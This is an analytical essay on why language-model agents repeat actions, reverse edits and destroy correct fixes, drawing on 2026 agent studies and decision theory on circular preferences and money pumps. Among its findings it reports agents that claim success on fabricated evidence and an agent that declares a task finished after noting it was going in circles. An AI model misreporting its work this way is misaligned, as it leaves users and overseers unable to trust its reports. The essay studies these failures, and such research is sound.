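# Looping, reversal and undone work in language-model agents that re-decide at every step

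## How an agent decides again at every step, and what is in question

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop to work through a task too long for a single answer. The model reads text, writes an action such as a shell command or a file edit, receives the result and writes the next action. People use such agents to fix bugs, search the web and operate other programs, and one task can take hundreds of steps. On tasks that long, agents sometimes do things that look senseless from outside. They repeat a command they have just run, drop one approach for another and then return to the first, or occasionally write a correct fix and then delete it.

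Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, describes something similar in people. Someone can make a series of choices that each look fine at the time and end up worse off by their own standards, even though nobody cheated them. Looping agents may be doing the same, or the model may be copying text in its context, or it may have lost the record of what it did. Several explanations can fit the same behaviour because a run proceeds one step at a time.

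### One step of a run

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the definitions of the tools the model may use, a note on the working directory and what commands may access, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a closing message, which ends the cycle, or a request to use a tool, such as one to print README.md. If the model requests a tool, Codex runs it, adds the request and the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the full prompt to the model again.

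Software that does this job is a scaffold (much of the literature calls it a harness). The text that the model sees at one step is the context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the cycle in a form equivalent to these two lines:

a_t ~ π(· | C_t)

C_{t+1} = C_t ⊕ (a_t, o_t)

C_t is the context at step t, π is the model, a_t is the action the model writes, o_t is the observation that comes back, and ⊕ means "append". The sign ~ means the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same context can produce different actions. A run's trajectory is its full sequence of actions and observations.

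The model itself retains nothing from one step to the next. Bolin describes Codex's requests as "fully stateless". Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the entire old prompt, because the model has no other access to it. A cache lets the provider reuse the computation for that shared beginning, which saves money but adds no information. The model's earlier reasoning is also lost unless the scaffold sends it back, as Codex does in encrypted form with the next request. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* mentions old reasoning among the things that scaffolds trim to save space. Once it is removed, the model can read what it did but not why.

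Files are a partial exception, since an edited file stays edited. But the model can use the file's new contents only if the edit is still in its context or it opens the file again. The same goes for logs. Anthropic's system keeps a permanent record of every event in a run, separate from the context, but a recorded event does not affect the next action until the model or the scaffold fetches it.

An agent keeps to a plan by choosing, at each step, an action that fits it. Codex has a tool the model can use to write down a plan, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes its coding agent, Claude Code, writing to-do lists. These plans are more text in the context, so when the model reads "next, rewrite the parser" at step 40, it still has to choose an action that fits. Without a written plan, the model has to work out from the task and the history what it was trying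 to do, and it may reach a different answer than it did at step 10.

Even a small chance of switching at each step makes a switch likely over a long run. If a model keeps its current approach with probability 0.95 at every step, independently, the chance that it never switches in 50 steps is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Real agents are steadier than this, because the earlier steps in the context make the model more likely to continue as before. This can also keep it repeating an approach that isn't working.

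### Repeats, reversals, cycling and undone work

Take an agent that is fixing a date-parsing bug in a Python library.

A repeat is an action identical to an earlier one that returns the same observation, as when an agent runs a test file, sees a failure, changes nothing, and runs the file again with the same result. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop this way. In one of its examples, an agent counting clusters of online servers on a grid searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the server it found as visited, and gets the same coordinates each time. Running the tests again after an edit is not a repeat if the results are new. The definition is a bit crude. It includes an agent that checks twice whether a slow build has finished and reads "still running" both times, even though the second check was reasonable. It also leaves out an agent that keeps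 rewording a useless search, because the actions are not identical.

A reversal is an action that undoes one of the agent's own earlier actions. For example, our agent changes a `<` to `<=` in the parser and changes it back three steps later.

Cycling involves approaches instead of single actions. An agent cycles when it leaves an approach and returns to it without having learned anything in between. For example, it starts to repair a regular expression, switches to a date library, then returns to the regular expression without having run any test or read any file relevant to the choice.

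Undone work is progress that an agent makes and then destroys or abandons. For example, an agent might correctly fix how a function handles months, then lose the fix when it later rewrites the whole function. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two rules that a program can use to identify undone work in failed runs, with a known correct fix as the reference. The first identifies runs in which the agent edited the right file at least three times but none of those edits survives in the final result. The second identifies edits that share more than half their tokens (word fragments) with the reference fix and that a later edit overwrites or corrupts.

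Going back is often the right thing to do. If the agent tries the date library, finds that it cannot read two-digit years and returns to the regular expression, the detour was useful. It differs from cycling because the agent has learned something, but the steps can look exactly the same. Useful backtracking is therefore hard to detect automatically, and the best available measure is not really designed to do so.

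*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the code is from a correct solution after each edit. The distance D(t) is the share of a known correct patch still missing from the code at time t, using the nearest correct patch if there are several. It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the code contains the whole patch. M(t) is the lowest distance so far. Backtracking is D(t) − M(t), which the paper describes as "coverage previously attained but currently lost". If the correct patch has six lines and the agent has written four, D is 0.33. If it then deletes three of them, D rises to 0.83 while M stays at 0.33, so backtracking is 0.5. The value is the same whether the agent deleted the lines by mistake or to isolate a second bug. Some runs that backtrack go on to solve the task.

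Loop counts are also hard to interpret. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) counts any return to an earlier state as a loop. It found that failed runs of coding agents contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as many loops as successful ones. In one set of complex navigation tasks the ratio was 0.65, so successful runs looped more, probably because they explored more. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a case from the web framework Django in which an agent spends five steps locating the fault and five patching it, then goes back to locating, patches again and runs a check. A backward move like that can come from a failed edit or from a better idea of where the fault lies.

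The largest comparison suggests that going back is a bad sign on average. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 runs from 126 agents, nearly all of them distinct pairings of a model with a scaffold. Success was associated with fewer revisits and less backtracking in at least 88% of the agents for which they could measure it. The direction of other associations varied between agents: 47 agents solved more tasks when they made fewer errors, and 48 solved more when they made more. These are correlations, and the shape of a trajectory alone does not establish what caused a run to succeed or fail.

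### What coherence asks of a series of choices

Coherence requires that a series of choices, rather than any single choice in it, not end in a result that is worse, by your own preferences, than one you could have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates the difference with John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God tells to take his son to a mountain and sacrifice him. Suppose that obeying God and saving the boy are such different values that neither option is better and they are not equal either. Then Abraham can reasonably set out, and at the foot of the mountain he can reasonably turn back. But he ranks turning back there below never having set out, because the trust between father and son is already damaged. Each choice is reasonable, but together they fail the requirement.

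An agent is in Abraham's position if, with no new reason, it abandons a half-finished rewrite for an approach it could have taken at the start.

Sequential incoherence is a pattern of choices over time whose result is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another result it could have reached. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introductory essay on rational choice, calls a course of action a "dominated strategy" when another course does strictly better. A self-pump is a narrower case, in which an agent loses something for nothing and no other party sets up the choices. The essay borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides between them.

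A person can keep circling the bay without being confused. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose. They keep moving because their preferences depend on the day. Similarly, when a coding agent goes from editing to testing and back forty times, it is usually because the preferred action changes with the situation.

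Whether a repeated or undone step is a loss to the agent "by its own preferences" is hard to judge, because it depends on what the agent values and what it knows. If the agent doesn't mind wasting steps, a useless call is no loss to it. But under a step limit, every repeat uses up a chance to finish, so it is a loss to any agent that prefers finishing. Kim and colleagues found five runs in which the agent produced a patch identical to the reference fix and later destroyed it. Judged against the reference, that is a loss, but the agent never saw the reference. If no test had shown it that the patch worked, it guessed wrong about its own code, which an agent with perfectly orderly preferences can also do.

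### Five explanations

Suppose the agent working on the date bug runs its failing test a third time without having edited anything since the first run. There are five explanations to examine.

1. Incoherent preferences. The model's ranking of the options goes in a circle or shifts from step to step, and the run follows it round.
2. Copied text. The test command already stands in the context twice, and language models tend to produce again what is already there. The model need not have weighed anything.
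3. Forgetting. The scaffold has shortened the history and the earlier test runs are gone from it. Given what the model can see, running the test is a sensible next move.
4. Replanning without commitment. The record is intact and the preferences are orderly, but the model works out what to do afresh each time and gives no weight to what it settled on before. This fits switching between approaches better than it fits an exact repeat.
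5. A fault in the task or the software. The error message may not identify the cause, or the task may have no solution. Gupta and colleagues describe scaffolds that change every match in a file when the model meant to change one, or that cut a long output so that the line reporting the failure disappears.

Several of these causes can operate in one run, and they need different repairs, some of which conflict. Putting the record of past actions back into the context should help an agent that forgot them, but it gives an agent that was copying more text to copy. Removing the record can also cause repetition. Gumaan tested six small models, none above 1.7 billion parameters, and found that deleting a failed call and letting the agent try again multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6, because the deletion restored the context that had produced the failed call. That figure may not hold for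 the much larger models that companies now deploy, but a model of any size that always picks its likeliest action will do the same thing in the same context. An agent that replans too freely needs something to hold it to a decision, such as a stored plan that software enforces. Circular preferences would call for a change in training or a rule that overrides the model's choice. If a bug in the editing tool kept an edit from reaching the file, someone has to fix the tool.

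The cause also matters for a larger argument about advanced AI, because much of the worry about misaligned systems assumes that a capable AI will pursue the wrong goal consistently over a long period. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI failures look like that or more like accidents. They ran 2025 models on the same tasks many times and measured what share of the error came from variation between runs. The share grew as the models reasoned longer and took more actions. They call this share error-incoherence. It differs from sequential incoherence, because an agent that gets stuck at the same place in every run has an error-incoherence of zero, even if its behavior within each run makes no sense.

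Loops within a run could add to the evidence on how coherent capable systems are, but only if they have certain causes. Loops caused by circular or drifting preferences would be direct evidence that the agent does not pursue goals consistently. Replanning without commitment would be weaker evidence, because storing a plan might prevent it. Copying would show that some of an agent's actions are not choices in the relevant sense, which makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. If the scaffold deleted the history or the tool was broken, the loop would not be evidence of incoherence, because an agent with fully coherent preferences could have looped too.

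## Loops, reversals and destroyed work on record

Loops are about as old as language-model agents. AgentBench, a set of agent tests from 2023, had a failure category that covered agents repeating themselves until they ran out of turns. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a label for runs in which the agent kept repeating a failed action. MAST, from the same year, lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Failure as a Process* that such work sorts failures after the fact and gives little idea of how a run that started well went wrong. Several studies from 2026 instead follow runs step by step. Some of them also include successful runs, and many of those loop too.

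### Finding the right code and losing it

Coding agents provide the best evidence on undone work, because each bug they work on has a known fix. Kim and colleagues collected 16,758 runs by seven models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five versions of Alibaba's Qwen3) in three scaffolds. SWE-Agent and OpenHands give the model dedicated tools for viewing and editing files, while LiveSWEAgent gives it only a command line. In 9,500 runs, the agent worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The rest used PolyBench Verified, which adds Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. A run succeeds if its final patch passes the project's tests.

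To locate a failure, they take the files and functions that the reference patch changes, on average 1.4 files and 2.1 functions per bug. They compute the share of those files the agent opened, the share of the functions it read, and the share of the functions it edited. The first of these shares below half determines the label. For example, an agent that opened one of three needed files failed at searching, whatever it did afterwards. If no share is below half, the agent edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch.

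For the five stronger models, this last group made up 60–69% of failures in SWE-Agent and OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified. On PolyBench Verified it made up 21–34%, because the agents more often failed to find or read the right code in the first place.

Kim and colleagues then used a program to sort 914 of these failures, all from SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified. The program classified each run by how much of the reference patch the agent's edits reproduced at some point, and by how often the agent edited the right files. Two of the resulting types are the kinds of undone work described earlier. Repeated edits that do not survive, which the paper calls "Confused Thrashing", account for 266 runs (29.1%). Near-correct edits that a later edit spoils, which it calls "Near-Correct Corrupted", account for 97 (10.6%). Together they make up 22.6% of all failed SWE-Agent runs on that benchmark, a total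 that includes runs that never reached the right code.

The thrashing figure may include runs that don't meet the definition, which requires that no edit survives. The sorting rule in the paper's appendix doesn't check for that. It applies the label to runs with three or more edits to the right file that did not come close enough to the reference to fit another type. An agent that made three edits towards a wrong fix, and kept all three, could be labelled as thrashing. One check gives the figure some support, though. A second author labelled 100 of the failures without seeing the program's labels and agreed with it on the broad category in 90. In the other ten, the author saw lost work where the program had not. They used the same written definitions, so the check tests whether the rule is consistent more than whether it measures the right thing.

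Most of the 97 near-correct edits that agents discarded contained only part of the fix. When Kim and colleagues compared the edits with the reference patches piece by piece, 5 were identical, 25 were nearly so, 66 matched in part and 1 did not match. The 30 identical or nearly identical edits are the strong cases, about 3% of the 914. All five identical patches pass the full test suite when resubmitted, so agents do sometimes destroy finished, working code. This is rare, occurring in about 0.3% of the failed SWE-Agent runs that the study could classify.

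### Why thrashing grows with run length

Thrashing accounts for 10.5% of the failures in the shortest quarter of the 914 runs and 52.9% in the longest quarter. Near-correct failures stay at about 10–11% throughout.

Thrashing increases with run length partly because the label requires three edits to one file, and a longer run has more chances to reach three. Kim and colleagues add that thrashing may itself make runs longer. Either effect would produce the correlation even if the model worked just as well at step 80 as at step 8. A model that gets worse as its context fills up would produce it too, so the correlation alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

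An agent can lose a near-correct fix in just two edits, a good one and a later bad one. The median gap between them was six steps, so even a short run has room for both. Longer runs had longer gaps but did not lose fixes more often. The researchers conclude that an overfull context is not the main cause of these losses, and suggest that the agent keeps refining a fix that needed no more work.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If every extra step carried the same risk of ruining a good fix, agents should lose more good fixes in long runs. But long runs tend to be attempts at harder bugs, where an agent may have fewer good fixes to lose, so the two effects could cancel out. The sample also leaves out every run in which the agent wrote a good fix and kept it, because those runs succeeded.

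### One fix, written twice

The paper's clearest worked example is a run by Qwen3-32B on a bug in the web framework Django. Django's standard text field, `CharField`, installs a check on the text's maximum length even when no maximum is set. The reference patch installs the check only if `self.max_length is not None`.

At turn 34 the agent writes this fix, which resolves the bug and would pass the tests. Fourteen steps later it makes the same fix again, but this time it replaces a larger block of code and leaves out a neighbouring line that sets `db_collation`, another property of the field. Without that line, `CharField` no longer initialises properly. The patch the agent finally submits contains a script for reproducing the error and no useful change to Django.

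The agent chose the same fix at both points, behaving the second time as if it had not already made it. This looks more like losing track of the work than a change in preference, though the sequence of edits alone can't establish why it happened.

The other two examples share the heading "Coherence Collapse" but fail in different ways, so an explanation that fits one may not fit the other. In one, GPT-5 edits Django's date parser twice, and the second edit overwrites the first. Its next two edits fail because its earlier edits had already changed the text it asks the tool to replace. It then gives up and modifies an unrelated file. In the other, GPT-5 correctly changes an import in the plotting library Matplotlib and never undoes it, but the run fails because of something the agent adds 22 turns later.

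Users of Cursor, a commercial code editor, have seen behaviour similar to the `CharField` run. In *Composer 2 keeps reverting and reapplying code changes repeatedly*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user running a build from April 2026 complained that the model kept undoing and remaking its changes with no clear trigger. A staff member confirmed the loop in the logs and called it a known pattern "where the model doesn't realize its edits were already applied". Cursor had seen similar behaviour from other models.

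The evidence is one complaint and a short reply without numbers, but the staff who replied could read the logs. Their reply explains why a model would apply an edit twice, but it doesn't really explain why the model would revert the edit in between. The staff member also suggested switching models or starting a new chat. If a new chat does help, something in the old conversation was probably keeping the loop going.

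### Repetition after the run has gone wrong

Zhao and colleagues studied agents working at a command line on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks such as configuring a server or repairing a repository. They gathered 3,843 runs from seven models in three scaffolds and annotated 1,794 of them, including 1,184 failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked and finalised each one.

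For every failed run they marked the error that decided the outcome and the point after which the agent never recovered. The median deciding error came at step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The most common cause, at 31%, was an assumption about the task or the machine that the agent had not checked. They then recorded what the agent mostly did with the steps it had left after the point of no return:

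| Main behaviour after the point of no return | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that cannot change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Keeps repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claims success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

In these runs, repetition uses a lot of computing time, but it often follows the mistake that made the run fail. An agent that has misdiagnosed the problem and is out of ideas tends to try the same thing again. Preventing the repetition would save computing time, but the agent might still fail the task.

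The 15% could overstate looping, because annotators judged whether an agent was pursuing "the same approach", which is much looser than an exact repeat. It could also miss some looping, because the label doesn't cover repetition before the point of no return. The study also dropped runs that timed out, and looping agents are probably more likely to time out.

One run in the paper contains an exact repeat, though Zhao and colleagues print it to illustrate something else. Gemini 2.5 Pro has to create a group and some user accounts, but gets an error saying that the program `sudo` does not exist. After several failures, the model writes that it will now try without `sudo`, then issues the same command as before, `sudo` included, which fails in the same way. Neither forgetting nor a change in preferences explains this repeat very well, because the model had just identified the problem and stated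 a sensible plan.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But the agent reacted to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, and did so before the point of no return in 37% of the failed ones.

### Long runs are not necessarily loops

If looping makes runs longer, longer runs should fail more often. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested this on 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

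Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But hard bugs cause both long runs and failures, so the study also compared agents on the same bug. On the 416 bugs that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The agents that succeed on these bugs are often the stronger ones, and their runs may be longer because they work more thoroughly. Still, the comparison shows that a long run can't be treated as evidence of a loop.

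Runs of nearly equal length can differ greatly. On one Django bug, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, made a single edit and solved the task. GPT-4, in the same scaffold, took 36 actions and produced 28 syntax errors without ever running the project's tests. On a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, Kimi K2 and GPT-4 each took 32 steps and went through a stretch of patching and failing. Kimi K2 got out of it and passed, but GPT-4, which had started patching at step 1 before reading any code, never got out.

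Mehtiyev and Assunção also closely examined 12 bugs that need only a small patch and that none of the 19 agents solved. In ten, the best agents fixed the problem in the wrong part of the program's design. In another, the agents lacked knowledge of the typesetting system TeX. In the last, the agent found a correct fix and then abandoned it. Twelve hand-picked bugs are not enough to estimate a rate, and the share was far smaller in Kim and colleagues' data, where five of 914 failures, about 0.5%, involved a destroyed patch. In both sets, most failing agents never found a correct fix.

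### Phones, desktops and browsers

Agents that operate graphical programs often loop. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models carry out 169 tasks in ten apps on real Android phones. They first mapped each app as a network of screens, 2,909 in all, so that they could locate every step of a run. Each model got every task twice, once as a short goal and once with the steps spelled out, for a total of 3,718 runs of at most 15 actions each.

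About 65% of the failed runs contained a loop, whether the instructions were short or spelled out the steps. This counts slightly against the idea that agents loop because they lack a plan, although detailed instructions also change which runs fail. Among successful runs, 21% of those with detailed instructions and 27% of those with short ones contained a loop. In 126 successful runs, the agent never left a correct path but still took some actions that made no progress.

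The study includes GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model than the ones in the large coding studies. It had the best success rate, 64% with either kind of instruction. It still looped sometimes, and when it did, the loops took up 39% of its steps with detailed instructions and 47% with short ones. Qwen3.8-27B did worst on this measure with either kind of instruction, at around 75%.

After leaving a correct path, GPT-5.6 Sol also returned to one least often of the eleven models, 56–58% of the time. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a hidden weakness, and it might be, but Sol also strayed less often than nine of the other ten models, so the cases where it did stray may have been the hardest.

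When the researchers split the tasks into two halves, the models' ranking by time lost to loops was nearly the same in both. Looping therefore seems to depend on the model and not just on a few awkward tasks. However, AI evaluators labelled the steps, and people checked a 10% sample. The researchers also set the models to favour their most likely output every time, which may encourage repetition.

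Some desktop agents detect their own loops. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on qwen3.7-plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. The agent scored 82.9, above the human reference of 72.4, and failed 71 tasks. During one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." In another it wrote that it might be "toggling the same checkboxes repeatedly". Both times it went on to declare the task finished and scored zero.

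Phrases like these, or others announcing a new approach, appeared in 83% of the failed runs and 45% of the successful ones. Failed runs averaged 25.6 such phrases and successful runs 3.5, but failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, so their rate per step was only about three times as high. Kumar and colleagues also track a "say-do gap", in which the agent announces a change and then repeats one of its last three actions, much as Gemini did with `sudo`. An agent that says it is going in circles has some record of its earlier steps, so forgetting can't fully explain the looping in these runs.

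The highest figures come from a web agent that runs on a small model. In 100 sampled runs of the 4-billion-parameter agent in *BrowserForge* (2026), 29 clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same. Another 22 kept going back to earlier pages, and 20 ended up scrolling. The repeated clicking is clearly a loop, but runs were counted as "back" after only three uses of the back button, which a person comparing prices could reach within a minute.

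*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared an agent that decides step by step with one that writes a full plan first. Repeats made up 21% of the step-by-step agent's actions and 19% of the planner's. Both scaffolds halt a run if the agent repeats an action more than three times on the same page, so longer loops of that kind could not occur.

### Games and other unfamiliar worlds

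An agent can be excellent at isolated choices and still go round in circles when it has to make a series of them. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) reports on an agent called Jev. Given a single request and a short list of tools, Jev picked the right tool 200 times out of 200. In text-based games, it took the same action in the same situation at least three times in 44 of 134 household tasks, 64 of 100 map-reading tasks and 51 of 100 cooking tasks. It failed 135 of the 159 tasks where it looped. The comparison isn't a fair one, because picking one tool is much easier than playing these games.

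*OdysseyArena* (2026) tests models in environments where they have to discover hidden rules by acting. The models often repeated invalid actions after the environment had rejected them, and models that looped more succeeded less. Weaker models frequently did worse than a program that acts at random, partly because the random program doesn't get stuck.

*UltraHorizon* (2025) found a less visible form of the same problem in very long exploration tasks, where agents settled on an early assumption and kept to a narrow strategy. If anything, these agents are too consistent, so an account of loops as constant switching doesn't explain their behavior.

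### What the rates can't tell us

The percentages above should not be ranked against each other, because the studies sample different things. Kim and colleagues' breakdown of lost work includes only failures, so it cannot show how often an agent overwrites a good fix, notices, and restores it in time. It also covers only SWE-Agent. The combined share of the two lost-work types ranged from 31% of GPT-5-mini's 914-set failures to 49% of Qwen3-32B's. Another scaffold, such as one that keeps less of the agent's history, could give quite different numbers.

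The counting rules differ too. Chen and colleagues count a loop when an identical call returns an identical result, anywhere in the run. *Stop Going in Circles* counts one only at the third occurrence. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires the same call with the same arguments on at least three turns in a row, and found this in 12.4% of the samples from one model. Another model in that study rarely gave up but got stuck on a plan and reused it after it had failed. At turn 71 of one run it wrote that it was giving up, then kept repeating this. A rule that counts only identical tool calls could miss such a loop.

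## The view that loops are incoherent choices

Loop counts show that agents return to approaches they had dropped, but not why. One explanation is that each choice reflects what the agent prefers at that step, and that these preferences form a cycle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates the point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with a traveller who keeps taking taxis round three Californian cities. Each taxi takes her to a city she prefers to the one she is in, but after three rides she is back where she began and has lost the fares and the afternoon. Yudkowsky writes that the time "was burned, and nobody else has it now", unlike the fares, which went to the drivers.

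### Three switches and fifteen minutes

Suppose an agent has 60 minutes left to fix a date-parsing bug. It can repair the regular expression (A), bring in a date library (B), or write a new parser (C). The agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Each switch takes five minutes of reading files and setting up. For simplicity, assume the agent learns nothing along the way and keeps none of the work.

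Write (A, 60) for "working on A with 60 minutes left", and let ≺ mean that the agent prefers what stands on the right. If its preferences are strong enough to survive the five-minute charge, then

(A, 60) ≺ (B, 55) ≺ (C, 50) ≺ (A, 45)

The agent makes all three switches, and each one is an improvement by its own ranking. But it also prefers more time to less on the same approach:

(A, 45) ≺ (A, 60)

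The agent could have kept (A, 60) by not switching. Instead, it ends up with the same approach and a quarter less time, so the result is dominated regardless of which approach is best.

In the usual version of this story, someone profits from the switching. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of this kind of reasoning, begins with a dean who has three job contracts. A new professor pays him $20 to swap the first for the second, $20 to swap the second for the third, and $20 to get the first one back. The dean makes the offers in the right order and keeps the money. The coding agent doesn't need anyone in the dean's role, because it can start a switch at any time, and the 15 minutes are lost whether or not anyone gains from them.

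An agent with circular preferences may never loop if switching takes too long. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up something to get it, but the amount may be tiny. If an agent would spend at most two minutes to get B instead of A, and switching takes five, it will stay with A.

One way to deny the loss is to say that "A after trying B and C" is a different outcome from plain A. Sometimes it is, for instance if the agent learned that the library can't read two-digit years. But if any difference in history could make two outcomes different, every sequence of choices would count as coherent, and the term would no longer rule anything out. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same when it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. A detour that taught the agent nothing gives it no reason to prefer the A it ends with to plain A.

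Gustafsson is also stricter than most about which losses count. He counts paying for something you could have kept for free, but not missing out on something better. His reason is a puzzle in which someone offers you a little more money at every step, but takes it all back with a penalty if you never stop. Wherever you stop, one more step would have earned you more, so even a perfectly orderly agent misses out on something better. A coding agent that could always improve its patch is in roughly this position.

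The broad definition of sequential incoherence covers any result worse than another the agent could have reached. An agent with circular preferences over three approaches always ranks one of the others above the one it takes, so it fails by that definition whatever it does. The self-pump is better evidence because the agent returns to its starting point with less.

### Preferences that go in a circle

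Circular preferences sound like a sign of confusion, but sensible criteria can produce them. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), describes several ways this can happen. The simplest is to compare options two at a time and prefer whichever wins on more criteria. Here is how that could work for the date bug:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copes with odd date formats | C (new parser) | B (library) | A (regular expression) |
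| Needs little new code | B | A | C |
| Leaves the rest of the project alone | A | C | B |

B beats A on the first and second criteria, C beats B on the first and third, and A beats C on the second and third. Each criterion ranks the approaches in a consistent order, and the circle appears only when the agent combines the rankings. Rabinowicz also gives a version with a hundred options and a hundred criteria, in which each step round the circle, including the one back to the start, is better on 99 of the criteria.

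A model choosing among three approaches could loop if, at each step, it compares its current approach with only one alternative by counting pros and cons. It would avoid the loop if it compared all three at once and kept to its choice.

The philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" has preferences of this kind but never retraces a step. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000. Each step up pays him $10,000 and adds too little current for him to feel, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting. He prefers every setting to the one below it, yet he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1000, where the pain is excruciating. An agent that keeps adding small, defensible changes to a patch could do something similar without triggering a loop detector.

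Circular preferences can't explain why an agent goes back and forth between just two options. Preferring B to A rules out preferring A to B, so a stable circle needs at least three options. Many of the recorded reversals involve only two, such as the edits that Cursor's model kept reverting and reapplying. If preferences cause these reversals, they must either change along the way or fail to rank the two options.

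### Preferences that change along the way

Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) is the classic treatment of people who make a plan and later don't want to follow it. Strotz, an economist, wanted to explain why some people overspend and why others pay to restrict their own future behaviour. The paper opens with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go.

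The standard mechanism is impatience. Suppose you value a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. A quick patch worth 4 will be available at step 10, and a thorough fix worth 10 at step 14. At step 0 you value these at 0.36 and 0.67, so you plan on the thorough fix. At step 10 you value them at 4 and 2, so you take the quick patch.

A preference that changes once and stays changed explains why someone abandons a plan, but not why they return to it. For a loop to occur, something has to change the preference back.

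A language model's context could change how it ranks its options. Suppose an agent is working on A, and its recent context is full of A's error messages. B looks cleaner, so it switches. A few steps later the context is full of B's errors, so it switches back. It has gone from (A, 60) to (B, 55) to (A, 50), where the numbers are minutes left. Its ranking of A against B has changed twice, but both rankings place (A, 50) below (A, 60), so it has lost ten minutes by either ranking.

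Leaving B counts as incoherence only if the error messages gave the agent no new information. An agent that discovers a serious problem with B has a good reason to leave. It has no such reason if it already knew about the problems with both approaches and the only change is where they appear in the text.

It is also fine to want different things at different times. The looping agent's problem is that it leaves each approach before getting anything out of it, unlike a commuter who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco, and gets a day's work done on each round trip.

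### Options that the agent can't rank

Sometimes an agent prefers neither of two options but doesn't find them equally good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Kay can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. Adding a seventh day at the beach doesn't settle the choice, as it would if the two options were exactly equal.

The same insensitivity can leave the agent worse off after a series of switches that each seem acceptable to it. Suppose it can't rank the regular expression against the library, because one is simpler and the other more reliable, and a five-minute difference doesn't settle the matter. It switches from (A, 60) to (B, 55) and then from (B, 55) to (A, 50), and it doesn't consider either switch a change for the worse. But (A, 50) is plainly worse than (A, 60). Abraham has the same problem when he turns back at the foot of the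 mountain. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this kind of switching "shuffling".

Broome's *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001), the source of the Abraham example, argues that if you have no reason for or against doing something, you can't create one just by deciding to do it. On that view, the agent's earlier decision to work on A gives it no reason to continue with A. The only reason against either switch is then the five minutes, which aren't enough to rule it out.

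Preferences of this kind allow a loop but don't force one. The agent could just as well have stayed on B. Gustafsson argues that the mistake is the first switch, since it can't lead to anything the agent prefers to staying and might lead to something worse. An agent that took that precaution would never start shuffling. (He goes on to construct a longer series of offers in which the precaution itself makes the agent pay for what it could have kept.)

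### Whether foresight helps

So far, the agent has decided on each switch without considering later ones. Whether it would still loop if it looked ahead may depend on how it chooses, and decision theorists distinguish several kinds of chooser.

- A myopic chooser treats every choice as the only one it will ever make.
- A naive chooser looks at all the plans open to it, picks one with an acceptable result and takes the first step, without asking whether it will stick to the plan later.
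- A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and chooses now with that in mind. It works backwards from the last choice, a method called backward induction.
- A resolute chooser picks a plan with an acceptable result and carries it out, even if it would have chosen differently at some later step without the plan.

Suppose the agent with the circular preferences gets three opportunities to switch, each time only to the next approach in the circle. What a sophisticated chooser does depends on whether its first refusal ends its opportunities to switch or leaves the same switch available at the next one.

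| Chooser | A refusal ends the matter | The option stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Three switches, ends at (A, 45) | Three switches, ends at (A, 45) |
| Naive | May make all three | May make all three |
| Sophisticated | One switch, ends at (B, 55) | Three switches, ends at (A, 45) |
| Resolute | Follows its plan, never ends at (A, 45) | Follows its plan, never ends at (A, 45) |

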